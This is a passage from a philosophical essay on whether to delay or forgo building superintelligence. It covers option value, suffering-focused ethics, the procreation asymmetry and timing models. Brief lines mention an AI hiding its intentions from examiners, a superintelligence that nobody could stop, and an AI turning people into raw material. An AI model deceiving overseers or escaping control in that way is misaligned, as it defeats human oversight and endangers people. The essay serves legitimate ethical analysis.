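If people learn the truth, waiting is worth 80 more than building now, and 90 more than never building. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for delay than for permanent refusal. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about forests. Waiting preserves the forest for now and lets people keep preserving it later, so it is better than committing to preserve it permanently if they might learn that development is preferable.

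Waiting is still worth 50 if research catches only half of the bad cases. But research can also raise false alarms. If it caught every bad case but wrongly stopped people from building in half of the good ones, waiting would be worth 45.

### What people could learn by waiting

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher assumed that this information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, where only an irreversible commitment produces new information, as might happen when releasing genetically modified organisms. The usual argument for waiting can then disappear.

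Superintelligence falls between these cases. People could study consciousness, bargaining between AIs and the goals of weaker systems without building a superintelligence, and they might learn whether digital workers would suffer or how to prevent a sign error. But building a superintelligence might be the only way to find out how one would behave once nobody could stop it. A ban that also stopped experiments on weaker AI would reduce what people could learn, though it might be safer if the experiments could cause suffering.

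Waiting may not be worthwhile even when it would yield useful information. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) shows that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, waiting for perfect information is better than building now if the loss from delay is less than 80. If research would catch only half of the bad cases, the loss must be less than 40 for waiting to be better.

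Option value has mattered more in some studies of real decisions than in others. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a small survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the value people placed on being able to learn before committing was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. For superintelligence, any estimate of option value would depend on guesses about the worst outcomes, because those outcomes account for most of the benefit of waiting.

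### Who decides when the waiting ends

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticises the related argument that humanity should avoid extinction so that wiser descendants can decide whether to continue. The people or AIs in charge of the worst futures, it argues, would probably lack the ability or the desire to end them. It quotes Gloor's observation that if careful altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes.

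This is also a good reply to anyone who wants to build superintelligence now and shut it down if it causes suffering. It is a weaker objection to waiting, because people could still refuse to build after a delay, though they might not want to. A commenter on the essay notes that keeping humanity's options open doesn't keep your own open, because other people may choose differently. The commenter compares this to paperclip maximisers pausing to reflect on whether their paperclips should be green or blue.

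If later decision-makers ignore the risk of suffering and build anyway, waiting is worth 10, the same as building now. It could be worth less if they are also more careless. With the payoffs in the example, the expected harm of building exceeds the expected benefit once the probability of the bad case is above one in nine, so an increase from 10% to 12% would make building a mistake.

For someone who distrusts later decision-makers, permanent refusal can be better than waiting. Suppose the good case is all happiness and the bad case is all suffering. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight values the bad case at −8,000 instead of −800. If research catches half of the bad cases and later people build whenever they see no warning, waiting is worth 90 − 0.05 × 8,000 = −310 to this person. Never building is worth 0, so they should prefer a permanent ban.

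If later people shared this person's values, they would see that research missed too many bad cases and would refuse to build. Waiting would then be worth 0, or up to 90 if research improved. So the reason to prevent later people from building is that they may care too little about suffering. But a ban that could bind them would be a form of lock-in.

### Whether a ban is easier to undo than superintelligence

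Supporters of a ban can argue that governments could always lift it, whereas nobody could undo a superintelligence that had taken control. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) questions whether governments could always lift a ban. Some moratoriums ended quickly, including the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research, but others became indefinite. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants.

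These cases show that bans can last for decades, but not that people can't lift them. Germany could have changed its policy, and people may still think that cloning humans is a bad idea. Barnett gives better reasons why a ban on advanced AI might continue by default. If lifting it required proof of safety, nobody might be able to provide it, since an AI could hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. As with a moratorium on digital minds, computing power could also build up during the ban and cause a sudden jump when it ended, so lifting the ban could become more dangerous the longer it lasted.

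Enforcement might do more lasting damage than the ban itself. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends applied to advanced AI for ten years, a billion-dollar training run would come to cost about 6,000 dollars. A ban would slow these trends only if it also restricted chips and research. Barnett therefore thinks a ban lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he says he is uncertain.

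Such a state could reach lock-in escape velocity. It would have a reason to watch everyone and no foreign rivals, and if the ban allowed AGI, it would also have machines to enforce its rules. Governments might create these powers for a temporary ban and find that nobody could take them away. Even if the regime fell, its effects could continue. Barnett points out that people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west, decades after communist rule ended.

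One commenter on Barnett's essay replied that countries would almost certainly rather give up the ban than accept totalitarian rule. If so, the ban would be more likely to collapse than to become permanent. Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not a far-fetched danger, because about 26% of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies. But the number of people living under national dictatorships is weak evidence of whether countries would accept a world government, which is a much bigger step.

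A ban that separate governments enforce and can still repeal is easier to reverse than a superintelligence beyond human control. This advantage mostly disappears if an AGI or an unchallengeable world government enforces the ban. Even then, a permanent police state confined to Earth could cause far less suffering than a hostile superintelligence spread across a galaxy.

### How long waiting remains worthwhile

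A ban also becomes irreversible if humanity dies out before lifting it. In the example, suppose that people will eventually learn the truth, that extinction has a value of zero, and that each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction. Waiting is then better than building now if the delay is no longer than about 2,200 years, or about 220 years if the risk is 1% a year. These limits don't account for other harms of waiting, such as the deaths of people whom superintelligence might have saved.

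Much longer delays could be worthwhile if the future is large enough. Barnett cites Bostrom's calculation that, for a utilitarian, a delay of more than ten million years might be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. The calculation assumes that people would still build an equally valuable civilisation afterwards. Barnett doubts that human values would survive so much cultural and biological change. He also expects each extra year of research to produce less than the one before, while some harms of the ban grow.

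Someone who gives no weight to happiness would never have a reason to build superintelligence if the good case contained only happiness, so the option to build it later would be worth nothing to them. The option would have value only if people might learn that superintelligence would prevent more suffering than it caused.

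## Ethical views that give suffering extra weight

Suffering-focused views differ in how much weight they give to the happiness lost by forgoing superintelligence. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. If the unhappy beings spend their whole lives in agony, and each is as badly off as each happy being is well off, the views differ on whether this future would be better than an empty universe.

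### Strict negative utilitarianism

Under strict negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering. Happiness matters only when it helps to reduce suffering. In his critical 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord traces the idea mainly to Karl Popper, who wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. Popper meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy. The philosopher R. N. Smart named it negative utilitarianism in 1958 and criticised it as a complete moral theory. A slightly milder version, lexical negative utilitarianism, lets happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering.

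Both versions imply that the test future is worse than an empty universe, and that it would still be worse if the only suffering in it were a toothache. In a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding quote the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who finds it absurd to prefer an empty universe to one with billions of ecstatic people and one brief toothache.

If happiness has no weight, dH drops out of the comparison, and the choice depends only on whether dS is above or below zero.

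### Exchange rates and priority for the worst off

Many people who think suffering matters more than happiness still accept some suffering in exchange for enough happiness. For someone with an exchange rate of 100, the agony in the test future cancels out 10^27 happy lives, which is only a hundred-millionth of those available. They would prefer the empty universe only if their exchange rate were above ten billion. Giving suffering moderate extra weight changes which outcome is better only when the amounts of happiness and suffering are much closer than this.

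Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit, whether relief from pain or added joy, matters more the worse off its recipient is. To tell it apart from negative utilitarianism, Ord suggests asking people whether they would rather spare a very happy person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose the second, or even hesitate, is at least partly moved by concern for the worst off. Ord thinks prioritarianism is also flawed, but much more plausible than negative utilitarianism.

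Prioritarians have no single exchange rate, because the weight they give to a life depends on how bad it is. Suppose, for example, that a life at welfare level w adds 1 − e^(−w) to the value of the future, so that each improvement adds less than the one before. A life at level −w then takes away e^w times as much value as a life at level +w adds. The exchange rate is about 2.7 at level 1 and about 22,000 at level 10. Slightly above level 23, it passes ten billion and the test future becomes worse than nothing. Sotala and Gloor point out that future technology may make possible worse states of mind than present biology allows, and a prioritarian would give those states the most weight.

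### Thresholds and tranquilism

On a threshold view, happiness can make up for headaches and disappointments, but no amount of it can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity, such as prolonged torture. If even one of the 10^25 unhappy beings suffers that badly, it would be better if the test future never existed. Happiness can decide a choice only if the options contain the same amount of suffering beyond the threshold, which will hardly ever be true of a choice about superintelligence.

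Gloor (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *Tranquilism*, through a theory of well-being inspired by Buddhism and Epicurus. On this theory, an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving, meaning a conscious need for the experience to be different. Pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but deep calm does this just as well. Gloor imagines that you are lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning and learn that a short walk in the cold would lead to the most intense pleasure of your life, which you would not remember afterwards. You might go, but Gloor thinks there is nothing wrong with staying in bed, since you lack nothing there.

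Some people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but don't mind it. If their pain isn't bad, craving may be what makes ordinary pain bad, which is some support for half of the theory. It doesn't support the other half, that joy adds nothing to a moment already free of craving. Gloor accepts that people who look inward may reach different conclusions about this.

On a tranquilist view of well-being, creating happy beings has no value in itself, so by that measure alone the empty universe is better than the test future. But Gloor doesn't offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory. People's goals may also matter in their own right. If people alive today want their descendants to fill the galaxy with joyful lives, a tranquilist could count the frustration of that wish as a loss, but not the absence of the joy itself.

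| View | Weight of the happiness forgone | Is the test future worse than an empty universe? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | None | Yes |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | Breaks ties only | Yes |
| Tranquilism | None as well-being, perhaps some through people's goals | Yes, judging by well-being alone |
| Threshold view | None against torture-level suffering, some against milder suffering | Yes, if anyone is past the threshold |
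| Prioritarianism | Less than the same gain for someone worse off | Only if the agony is deep enough |
| Weighted view | Divided by k | Only if k is above ten billion |
| Classical utilitarianism | Full | No |

### Urgency and the judgement of victims

The basic case for these views is that severe suffering is urgent in a way that missing happiness is not. Knutsson and Vinding observe that people call a famine an emergency, but would not use the word for a contented person's lack of more intense pleasure. Suffering also has a victim, who may judge that nothing could make up for it, whereas no one is there to complain if a happy being is never created. Knutsson and Vinding ask what could entitle anyone to overrule a victim who finds the suffering unbearable and never agreed to it. In his 2020 book *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding collects many arguments for giving suffering priority. He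 also argues for minimising extreme suffering on the basis of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

A classical utilitarian can accept much of the point about urgency. Ord notes that relieving suffering often does more good than making happy people happier, even if suffering and happiness count equally. The appeal to the victim's judgement is harder for a classical utilitarian to accept, because they have to say that the victim's agony was worth it overall for the sake of others.

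The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld defends a similar conclusion with a thought experiment from William James, which Ursula Le Guin later developed into a story. In the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Some citizens walk away, and many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that this sympathy shows a belief in thresholds. Walking away does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong. Mogensen imagines a version in which the child lives in a distant country, the city's happiness doesn't come from the child's misery, and rescuing the child would destroy the city. Mogensen reacts differently to this version, while Mayerfeld's reaction stays the same when nobody benefits from the suffering.

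Both versions have counterparts in a future with superintelligence. An economy that depended on the misery of digital workers would resemble Omelas, while minds that suffered because of a design error would be more like the distant child.

### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen also shows that two widely shared beliefs lead to a threshold view. The first is that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that adding happy lives makes things worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, even if the latter are only slightly bad. The proof also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the comparison.

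The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion. This contradicts the first belief. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
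2. Take any population of happy lives. By the second belief, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy lives too, however many there are.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Someone could avoid it by giving up the first belief, but they would then have to accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones, as classical utilitarians already do. Denying that all populations are comparable helps less, because ten billion tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of happiness. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10^28, and ten billion is one in a billion billion of them.

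The remaining option is to give up the second belief and hold that some lives are good enough to make up for any number of slightly bad ones. In one such theory, each life has two scores, one for deep matters such as meaning and autonomy and one for trivial pleasures and pains. Totals on the second score matter only when totals on the first are tied. Torture presumably lowers the first score, so enough deeply good lives could outweigh it.

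This choice would also affect how much simple digital minds matter. If their lives were only slightly bad, a large enough number of them could outweigh a flourishing civilisation on the second belief, but might never do so without it.

### Exposing others to risk without their consent

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, considers who bears a risk and who stands to gain from it. Most people would accept a slightly higher risk to pedestrians if someone drove an injured person to hospital a little faster than is safe to save them from chronic pain, but not if the purpose were to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the second kind of gain a "pure benefit" because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

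Creating vast numbers of happy beings at the risk of astronomical suffering is hard to justify for several reasons. The possible harm is extreme, future beings cannot consent, and the benefit would be added happiness rather than relief from harm. A surgeon's patient risks pain for the patient's own sake, but a good future and a terrible one would probably contain different individuals, so those in the terrible future would suffer for a gamble that could only have benefited others. If the people who decide are partly seeking a sense of cosmic purpose, they also gain something from a risk that others bear.

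This argument doesn't depend on a high exchange rate. Someone could count happiness and suffering equally when comparing outcomes and still think it wrong to risk some people's torture for other people's joy. Knutsson concludes that efforts to create future value should generally reduce the risk of severe large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. By that standard, it is wrong to build superintelligence for the sake of future happiness if dS is positive, however large dH is.

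The argument is weaker if people want superintelligence to cure diseases or end poverty, because these are not pure benefits. It also counts against having children and against any effort to keep humanity going, since every child and every later generation faces some risk of terrible suffering. Knutsson accepts that imposing this risk is a moral drawback. People in the baseline future would face risks too, but Knutsson suggests that failing to create something that might have protected them may not count as imposing a risk, or may count less. The case for forgoing superintelligence on these grounds depends heavily on that distinction.

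### Ord's objections

Ord has a separate objection to each version of negative utilitarianism. Against the strict version, he imagines a joyful utopia that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving people with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. Nobody would suffer, so a strict negative utilitarian wouldn't care whether it happened. A lexical negative utilitarian would have to cause this loss if doing so spared one person the prick of a rose thorn.

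In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that there is no positive well-being to lose. Knutsson reports never having had an experience that deserved to be called better than neutral, and feeling mainly relief at moments of great accomplishment. Most people would describe their own lives differently, and Knutsson admits to not knowing what more to say to them, so this testimony is a weak reason to disregard everyone else's forgone happiness.

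Ord argues against thresholds by appealing to continuity. He imagines a hundred steps from a pinprick to extreme agony, each barely noticeable. If each step makes the pain at most twice as bad, agony is at most 2^100, or about 10^30, times as bad as a pinprick. Because that number is finite, if some happiness can make up for a pinprick, enough of it can make up for agony. A defender of thresholds has to reply either that a tiny increase in suffering at some step makes things infinitely worse, or that extra happiness eventually stops adding much value.

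The defender can reply that long chains of reasonable-looking steps are untrustworthy. In one such chain, each trade doubles the number of people who might be spared but lowers the chance of sparing them, until there is almost no chance of sparing anyone. Even if Ord is right, it follows only that the exchange rate is finite. Someone with an exchange rate of 10^30 would reject the test future as firmly as someone who refused all trades.

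Ord objects that weighted views may be meaningless, since happiness and suffering have no common natural unit. If one unit of happiness is defined as the amount that makes up for one unit of suffering, everyone's exchange rate is 1. The same problem affects the formula dH − k × dS. In a short video, Benthamite proposes a physical standard based on a fixed number of particles. The happiest brain they could form would define one unit of happiness, and the most miserable brain would define one unit of suffering. That would give k a meaning, though nobody can measure either unit.

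If the units instead measure how much an experience contributes to someone's own well-being, Ord has a further objection, which he means to apply to every version. Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. This would improve every life, yet anyone with an exchange rate above 2 has to oppose it. The objection is a good one against using such a rate within a single life. It applies much less to s-risks, where the beings in agony receive none of the happiness. It also doesn't apply to Mogensen's threshold, which concerns whole lives and leaves people free to accept pain for a better life.

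Ord also wrote that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without enough caveats. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several academics who have endorsed the view or something close to it, including Clark Wolf and J. W. N. Watkins.

### The world destruction argument

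The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make it right to kill everyone painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem in Swedish in 1955, and R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958. Strict negative utilitarians who would forgo superintelligence to avoid suffering also seem committed to preferring an empty Earth, other things being equal, because a future without superintelligence will still contain suffering.

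Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a similar implication. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total happiness was slightly greater, a classical utilitarian would have to approve, even if the victims lived in a paradise without suffering. Superintelligence makes this less far-fetched, since an AI with classical utilitarian values might use people as raw material for happier minds. Knutsson finds this implication more objectionable, because people more readily accept killing to prevent something terrible than killing to create more joy.

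The reply works against classical utilitarians, and Knutsson expects it to work against prioritarians as well. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. But the reply doesn't work against someone who rejects both theories because both can permit mass murder. Mogensen considers the apparent desirability of extinction the most serious drawback of a threshold view, though one could set the threshold so low that perhaps no life would ever fall below it. A threshold that low is less convincing as a solution if future minds could suffer more intensely than any human. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on needs instead of pleasure and pain so that it no longer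 requires the end of all sentient life.

Suffering-focused writers reject violence and deliberate attempts to make extinction more likely, partly for moral reasons. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a belief about which outcomes are best doesn't determine what anyone may do. A person can think that nothing has positive value and still hold that killing is wrong, that death harms those who want to live, or that people have rights nobody may violate.

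Other reasons not to end humanity apply even to someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Knutsson notes that wild animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, that another civilisation might evolve and spread through space, and that humanity, had it survived, might have reduced suffering elsewhere. Using advanced AI to end humanity could be especially disastrous by this standard, because the AI might expand beyond Earth and create far more sentient beings than it killed. People who want to reduce suffering also need cooperation from others who value the future, and violence would discredit their cause. A failed attempt could leave the survivors in a poorer and more hostile world, where the conflicts that lead to s-risks would be more likely.

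## What is lost if future people are never created

If superintelligence filled a galaxy with happy people, nearly all of them would otherwise never have existed. Classical utilitarians count their absence as an enormous loss. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) imagines a good future that contains 10^20 flourishing lives. Raising its probability by one in a billion would be worth 100 billion lives on average, more than ten times the number of people alive today.

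Many people resist this conclusion because nobody misses out if those lives never begin. If they are right, most of the happiness in dH doesn't count in favor of building superintelligence. The suffering in dS is harder to discount, because anyone created to suffer would exist to experience it.

### The procreation asymmetry

The procreation asymmetry is the view that there is a reason not to create miserable lives, but no reason, or only a weaker one, to create happy lives. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits the philosopher Jan Narveson with first formulating it in 1967, and bases its own wording on later versions by Jeff McMahan and Johann Frick. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley quotes Narveson's 1973 slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

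Thomas explains the usual rationale in a talk about the 2019 paper. If we create someone who lives in misery, that person is our victim and can complain about what we did. If we decide not to create someone who would have been happy, nobody exists to complain.

*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the asymmetry at length. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020) argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. Promises work similarly. You should keep any promise you make, but you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Likewise, you should make sure anyone you create has a good life, but you break no obligation by creating nobody.

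In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise this account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions between kinds of reasons. The comparison with promises is also open to doubt, because keeping a promise mainly avoids a wrong, whereas a happy life seems to contain something worth having.

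### Views on which only some people count

The asymmetry is often part of a person-affecting view. On such a view, in the strict sense, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Thornley uses the term more broadly, for any view on which the importance of a person's welfare depends on when, or in which possible outcomes, that person exists. Some such views give full weight only to people alive now, and others only to people who will exist whatever we choose.

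A *symmetric* person-affecting view ignores the welfare, good or bad, of anyone who would exist only as a result of our decision. It would so dismiss most s-risks, including the torment of the 10^22 digital minds around a star. Few people can accept this. Thornley gives the example of Nikita, who imposes a small cost on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. A symmetric view implies that Nikita acts wrongly.

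Anyone who worries about s-risks therefore needs an *asymmetric* view, which counts the misery of new people. These views still disagree about what the happiness of new people can do. None of them ever requires us to create happy people, but some let happy lives make up for harm:

| Type of view | Can happy new lives make up for miserable new lives? | Can they make up for harm to existing people? |
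|---|---|---|
| Very hard | No | No |
| Hard | Yes | No |
| Soft | Yes | Yes |

On a very hard view, it would be wrong to create the future described earlier, with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 beings in agony, if the alternative were to create nobody. On hard and soft views, creating it is permissible provided that nobody already alive is harmed, because the happy lives far outnumber the miserable ones. So the asymmetry shows that superintelligence is too dangerous only if happy lives can't make up for miserable ones, or if suffering gets a great deal of extra weight.

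Thornley's own objection to person-affecting views uses cases of fission, in which one person splits into two. Thornley argues that in these cases such views either face the same problems as their rivals or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Digital minds would make fission common. If someone alive today uploaded their mind and made a million happy copies, defenders of a person-affecting view would have to decide whether the copies were new people, whose happiness gave no reason to create them, or the same person living a million happy lives at once.

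### Benatar and Fehige

David Benatar goes further than the asymmetry and holds that even a very happy life is no better than never existing. He argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that good, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who never exists avoids all pain and is deprived of nothing. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is a harm whenever a life contains any pain, as every actual life does.

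Christoph Fehige argues from preferences to a similar conclusion in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). Suppose we give Kate a pill that makes her want a certain tree in Sydney to be red, and we paint the tree red. Fehige thinks we have done Kate no good, because creating a desire and satisfying it leaves her no better off than if she had never had it. A frustrated desire, however, is bad. A new person has many new desires, so creating one does no good even if all of them are satisfied, and does harm if any are not.

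Both views give the happiness of new people no weight against their suffering. As far as new people are concerned, the choice about superintelligence therefore depends only on whether dS is positive, as it does under strict negative utilitarianism. Both views also imply that the baseline future is bad, because people would go on having children. Someone who holds either view therefore has no special reason to prefer a world without superintelligence unless that world would contain less suffering.

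Fehige's example is more persuasive about Kate's tree than about a whole life. Most people who are glad to be alive don't think of their lives as a series of problems that somebody created and then solved. But a follower of Benatar can accept that they are glad and still deny that they would have lost anything by never existing.

### The non-identity problem

Decisions about superintelligence would change who exists later, which causes trouble for any view that judges choices by the complaints people would have about them. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In Thornley's version, we can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, a different person with a welfare of 1. Creating Healthy seems clearly better. But if we create Unhealthy, that person has no complaint, because their life is just worth living and they couldn't have had any other.

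On "narrow" views, we may create either person. On "wide" views, we must create Healthy, because Healthy and Unhealthy are treated as if they were the same person. Wide views give the more intuitive answer here, but Thomas suggests a case where they don't. If we could create either a horse with a good life for a horse or a human with a better life, creating the horse wouldn't seem wrong. We could face similar choices between simple, contented digital minds and more complex ones.

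The non-identity problem matters less for s-risks than for efforts to make a good future better. Suppose building superintelligence now would lead to a trillion people with lives barely worth living, while building it more carefully would lead to a trillion different people with wonderful lives. On a narrow view, nobody in the worse future could complain. But if the people in the worse future were miserable, they could all complain on either kind of view. Thomas therefore expects a great many views to support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

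Several philosophers have tried to solve the non-identity problem while keeping the asymmetry. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* presents a view on which suffering can require us not to create a life, while happiness can only permit us to create one. Aaron's *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023) also proposes a single explanation for both puzzles.

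### Why added lives can't simply be neutral

The obvious formulation of Narveson's slogan, that adding a happy person leaves the value of the world unchanged, leads to a contradiction. If creating Eve with a good life and creating her with an even better life are each exactly as good as not creating her, the two lives must be equally good, even though the second is better for Eve.

Defenders can avoid the contradiction by talking about what we ought to choose instead of how good each outcome is. But they then face a different problem, which Thomas illustrates with three options. Adam, who can stand for the present generation, exists in all three. The numbers are levels of welfare.

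| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Equal | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Unequal | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We should choose Equal over Alone, because Adam is better off in Equal and the new people have good lives. We should choose Unequal over Equal, because the same people exist in both and are better off on average in Unequal. On a hard view, however, we should choose Alone over Unequal, because Unequal harms Adam and the happiness of new people can't make up for that. So for each option, there is another that we should choose over it.

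Elections can produce the same kind of cycle, so Thomas borrows a method from voting theory that accounts for the strength of each reason. Choosing Unequal over Equal adds 30 units of welfare in total, while each of the other two comparisons depends on only 5 units for Adam. The method therefore rules out Equal and permits either Alone or Unequal. This answer is workable, but someone who accepts the asymmetry can't assume, as ordinary expected-value reasoning does, that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They therefore can't just remove the happiness of new people from dH and use the formula dH − k × dS as before.

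### The asymmetry when outcomes are uncertain

Thomas imagines creating Eve, whose life will be excellent unless a tossed coin lands on its edge, in which case it will be slightly bad. If we had to minimise expected harm and counted no harm in failing to create her, we could not create Eve. The same reasoning would rule out ever having a child, since nobody can know in advance whether a new person will be happy.

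Thomas finds this implausible and proposes that we may create people whose lives will be good in expectation, though we don't have to. Three principles then extend this from one person to many:

- Two choices should get the same answer if each person faces the same odds in both.
- They should also get the same answer if, however events turn out, the same number of people fare equally well or badly in both. It doesn't matter which people they are.
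- Multiplying everyone in a choice by the same number makes no difference.

Together, these principles mean that a one-in-a-million risk of misery for one child is no different from the certainty that one of a million children will be miserable. So if we may create one child despite that risk, we may also create the million children.

The conclusion is much more favourable to superintelligence than the asymmetry might suggest. Let M be the expected misery in the bad lives that superintelligence adds, and G the expected happiness in the good lives. On one of Thomas's hard views, new people count against building superintelligence by M − G if M is larger, and by nothing if G is larger. If M is 10 and G is 1,000, the objection disappears, but the remaining 990 units of happiness give no reason to build. McMahan similarly distinguishes happiness that gives a reason to create someone from happiness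 that merely cancels a reason against it.

Someone with an exchange rate of k would compare k × M with G instead. New people would then count against building only if k is greater than G / M, which is very close to the original condition, k > dH / dS. The exchange rate therefore matters about as much as it did without the asymmetry. The difference is that when k is too low to justify forgoing superintelligence, a classical utilitarian must build it for the sake of the new people, while someone who accepts this version of the asymmetry may build it or not, as far as new people are concerned.

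People who worry about s-risks may think it matters who suffers. A child who faces a small risk of misery also has a large chance of happiness, but a digital worker whose design makes it suffer never had that chance. As Knutsson argues, the victims of a terrible future would suffer for a gamble that could only have benefited others.

### Extinction and the long run

Thomas also compares three policies for humanity's long-term future. Under the status quo, the future will probably be great, but there are small, equal chances of extinction and of a "drab" future, in which lives are barely worth living on average and many are bad. The other two policies require the same sacrifice from people alive now. One would replace extinction with a great future, and the other would replace the drab future with a great one.

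All four theories that Thomas develops reject the status quo and permit us to replace the drab future, and the two hard theories require us to replace it. None requires us to prevent extinction. These results assume that the expected misery in the drab future is greater than the loss to people alive now. One variant that Thomas tentatively rejects would require the status quo.

So under the asymmetry, people alive today can be obliged to make sacrifices to prevent future misery, but not to make the future larger. This gives some support to forgoing superintelligence. But forgoing it would remove the great futures it makes possible along with the terrible ones, whereas Thomas's policy removes only a bad future and replaces it with a better one for the same number of people.

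Critics often object that the asymmetry makes extinction seem acceptable. Knutsson, discussing Nils Holtug's version of this objection, notes that a fair test has to compare outcomes that differ only in the welfare of the added people. Extinction would also end languages, traditions and projects that people care about, so someone may be horrified by it without thinking that uncreated people have lost anything.

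### What forgoing superintelligence would cost people alive today

Even if people who are never created lose nothing, people who already exist might lose something from forgoing superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

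The simplest model in the paper assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, everyone's risk of death would stay as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

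(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, life expectancy is highest if people wait about nine years and then launch superintelligence with a 32% risk of killing everyone. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In most of the models, the best delay is at most a few years, but it is much longer when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly.

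The paper sets aside future generations and what Bostrom calls "arcane" matters, including digital minds with moral status and trade between superintelligences. These exclusions remove most routes to an s-risk and nearly all of its possible victims. The model also gives every year of life a positive value, so death is the worst outcome anyone in it can face.

### Adding fates worse than death

A small change allows for worse outcomes. The following extension is new here and does not come from Bostrom's paper. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, and a chance h that it keeps people alive for 1,400 years in a terrible state, with each year as bad as q ordinary years are good. Otherwise people live for 1,400 good years. Building is better for existing people if

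1,400 × (0.9 − h) − 1,400 × q × h > 40

which simplifies to

**h × (1 + q) < 0.87**

| Ordinary good years needed to make up for one terrible year (q) | Highest acceptable chance of the terrible outcome (h) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% |

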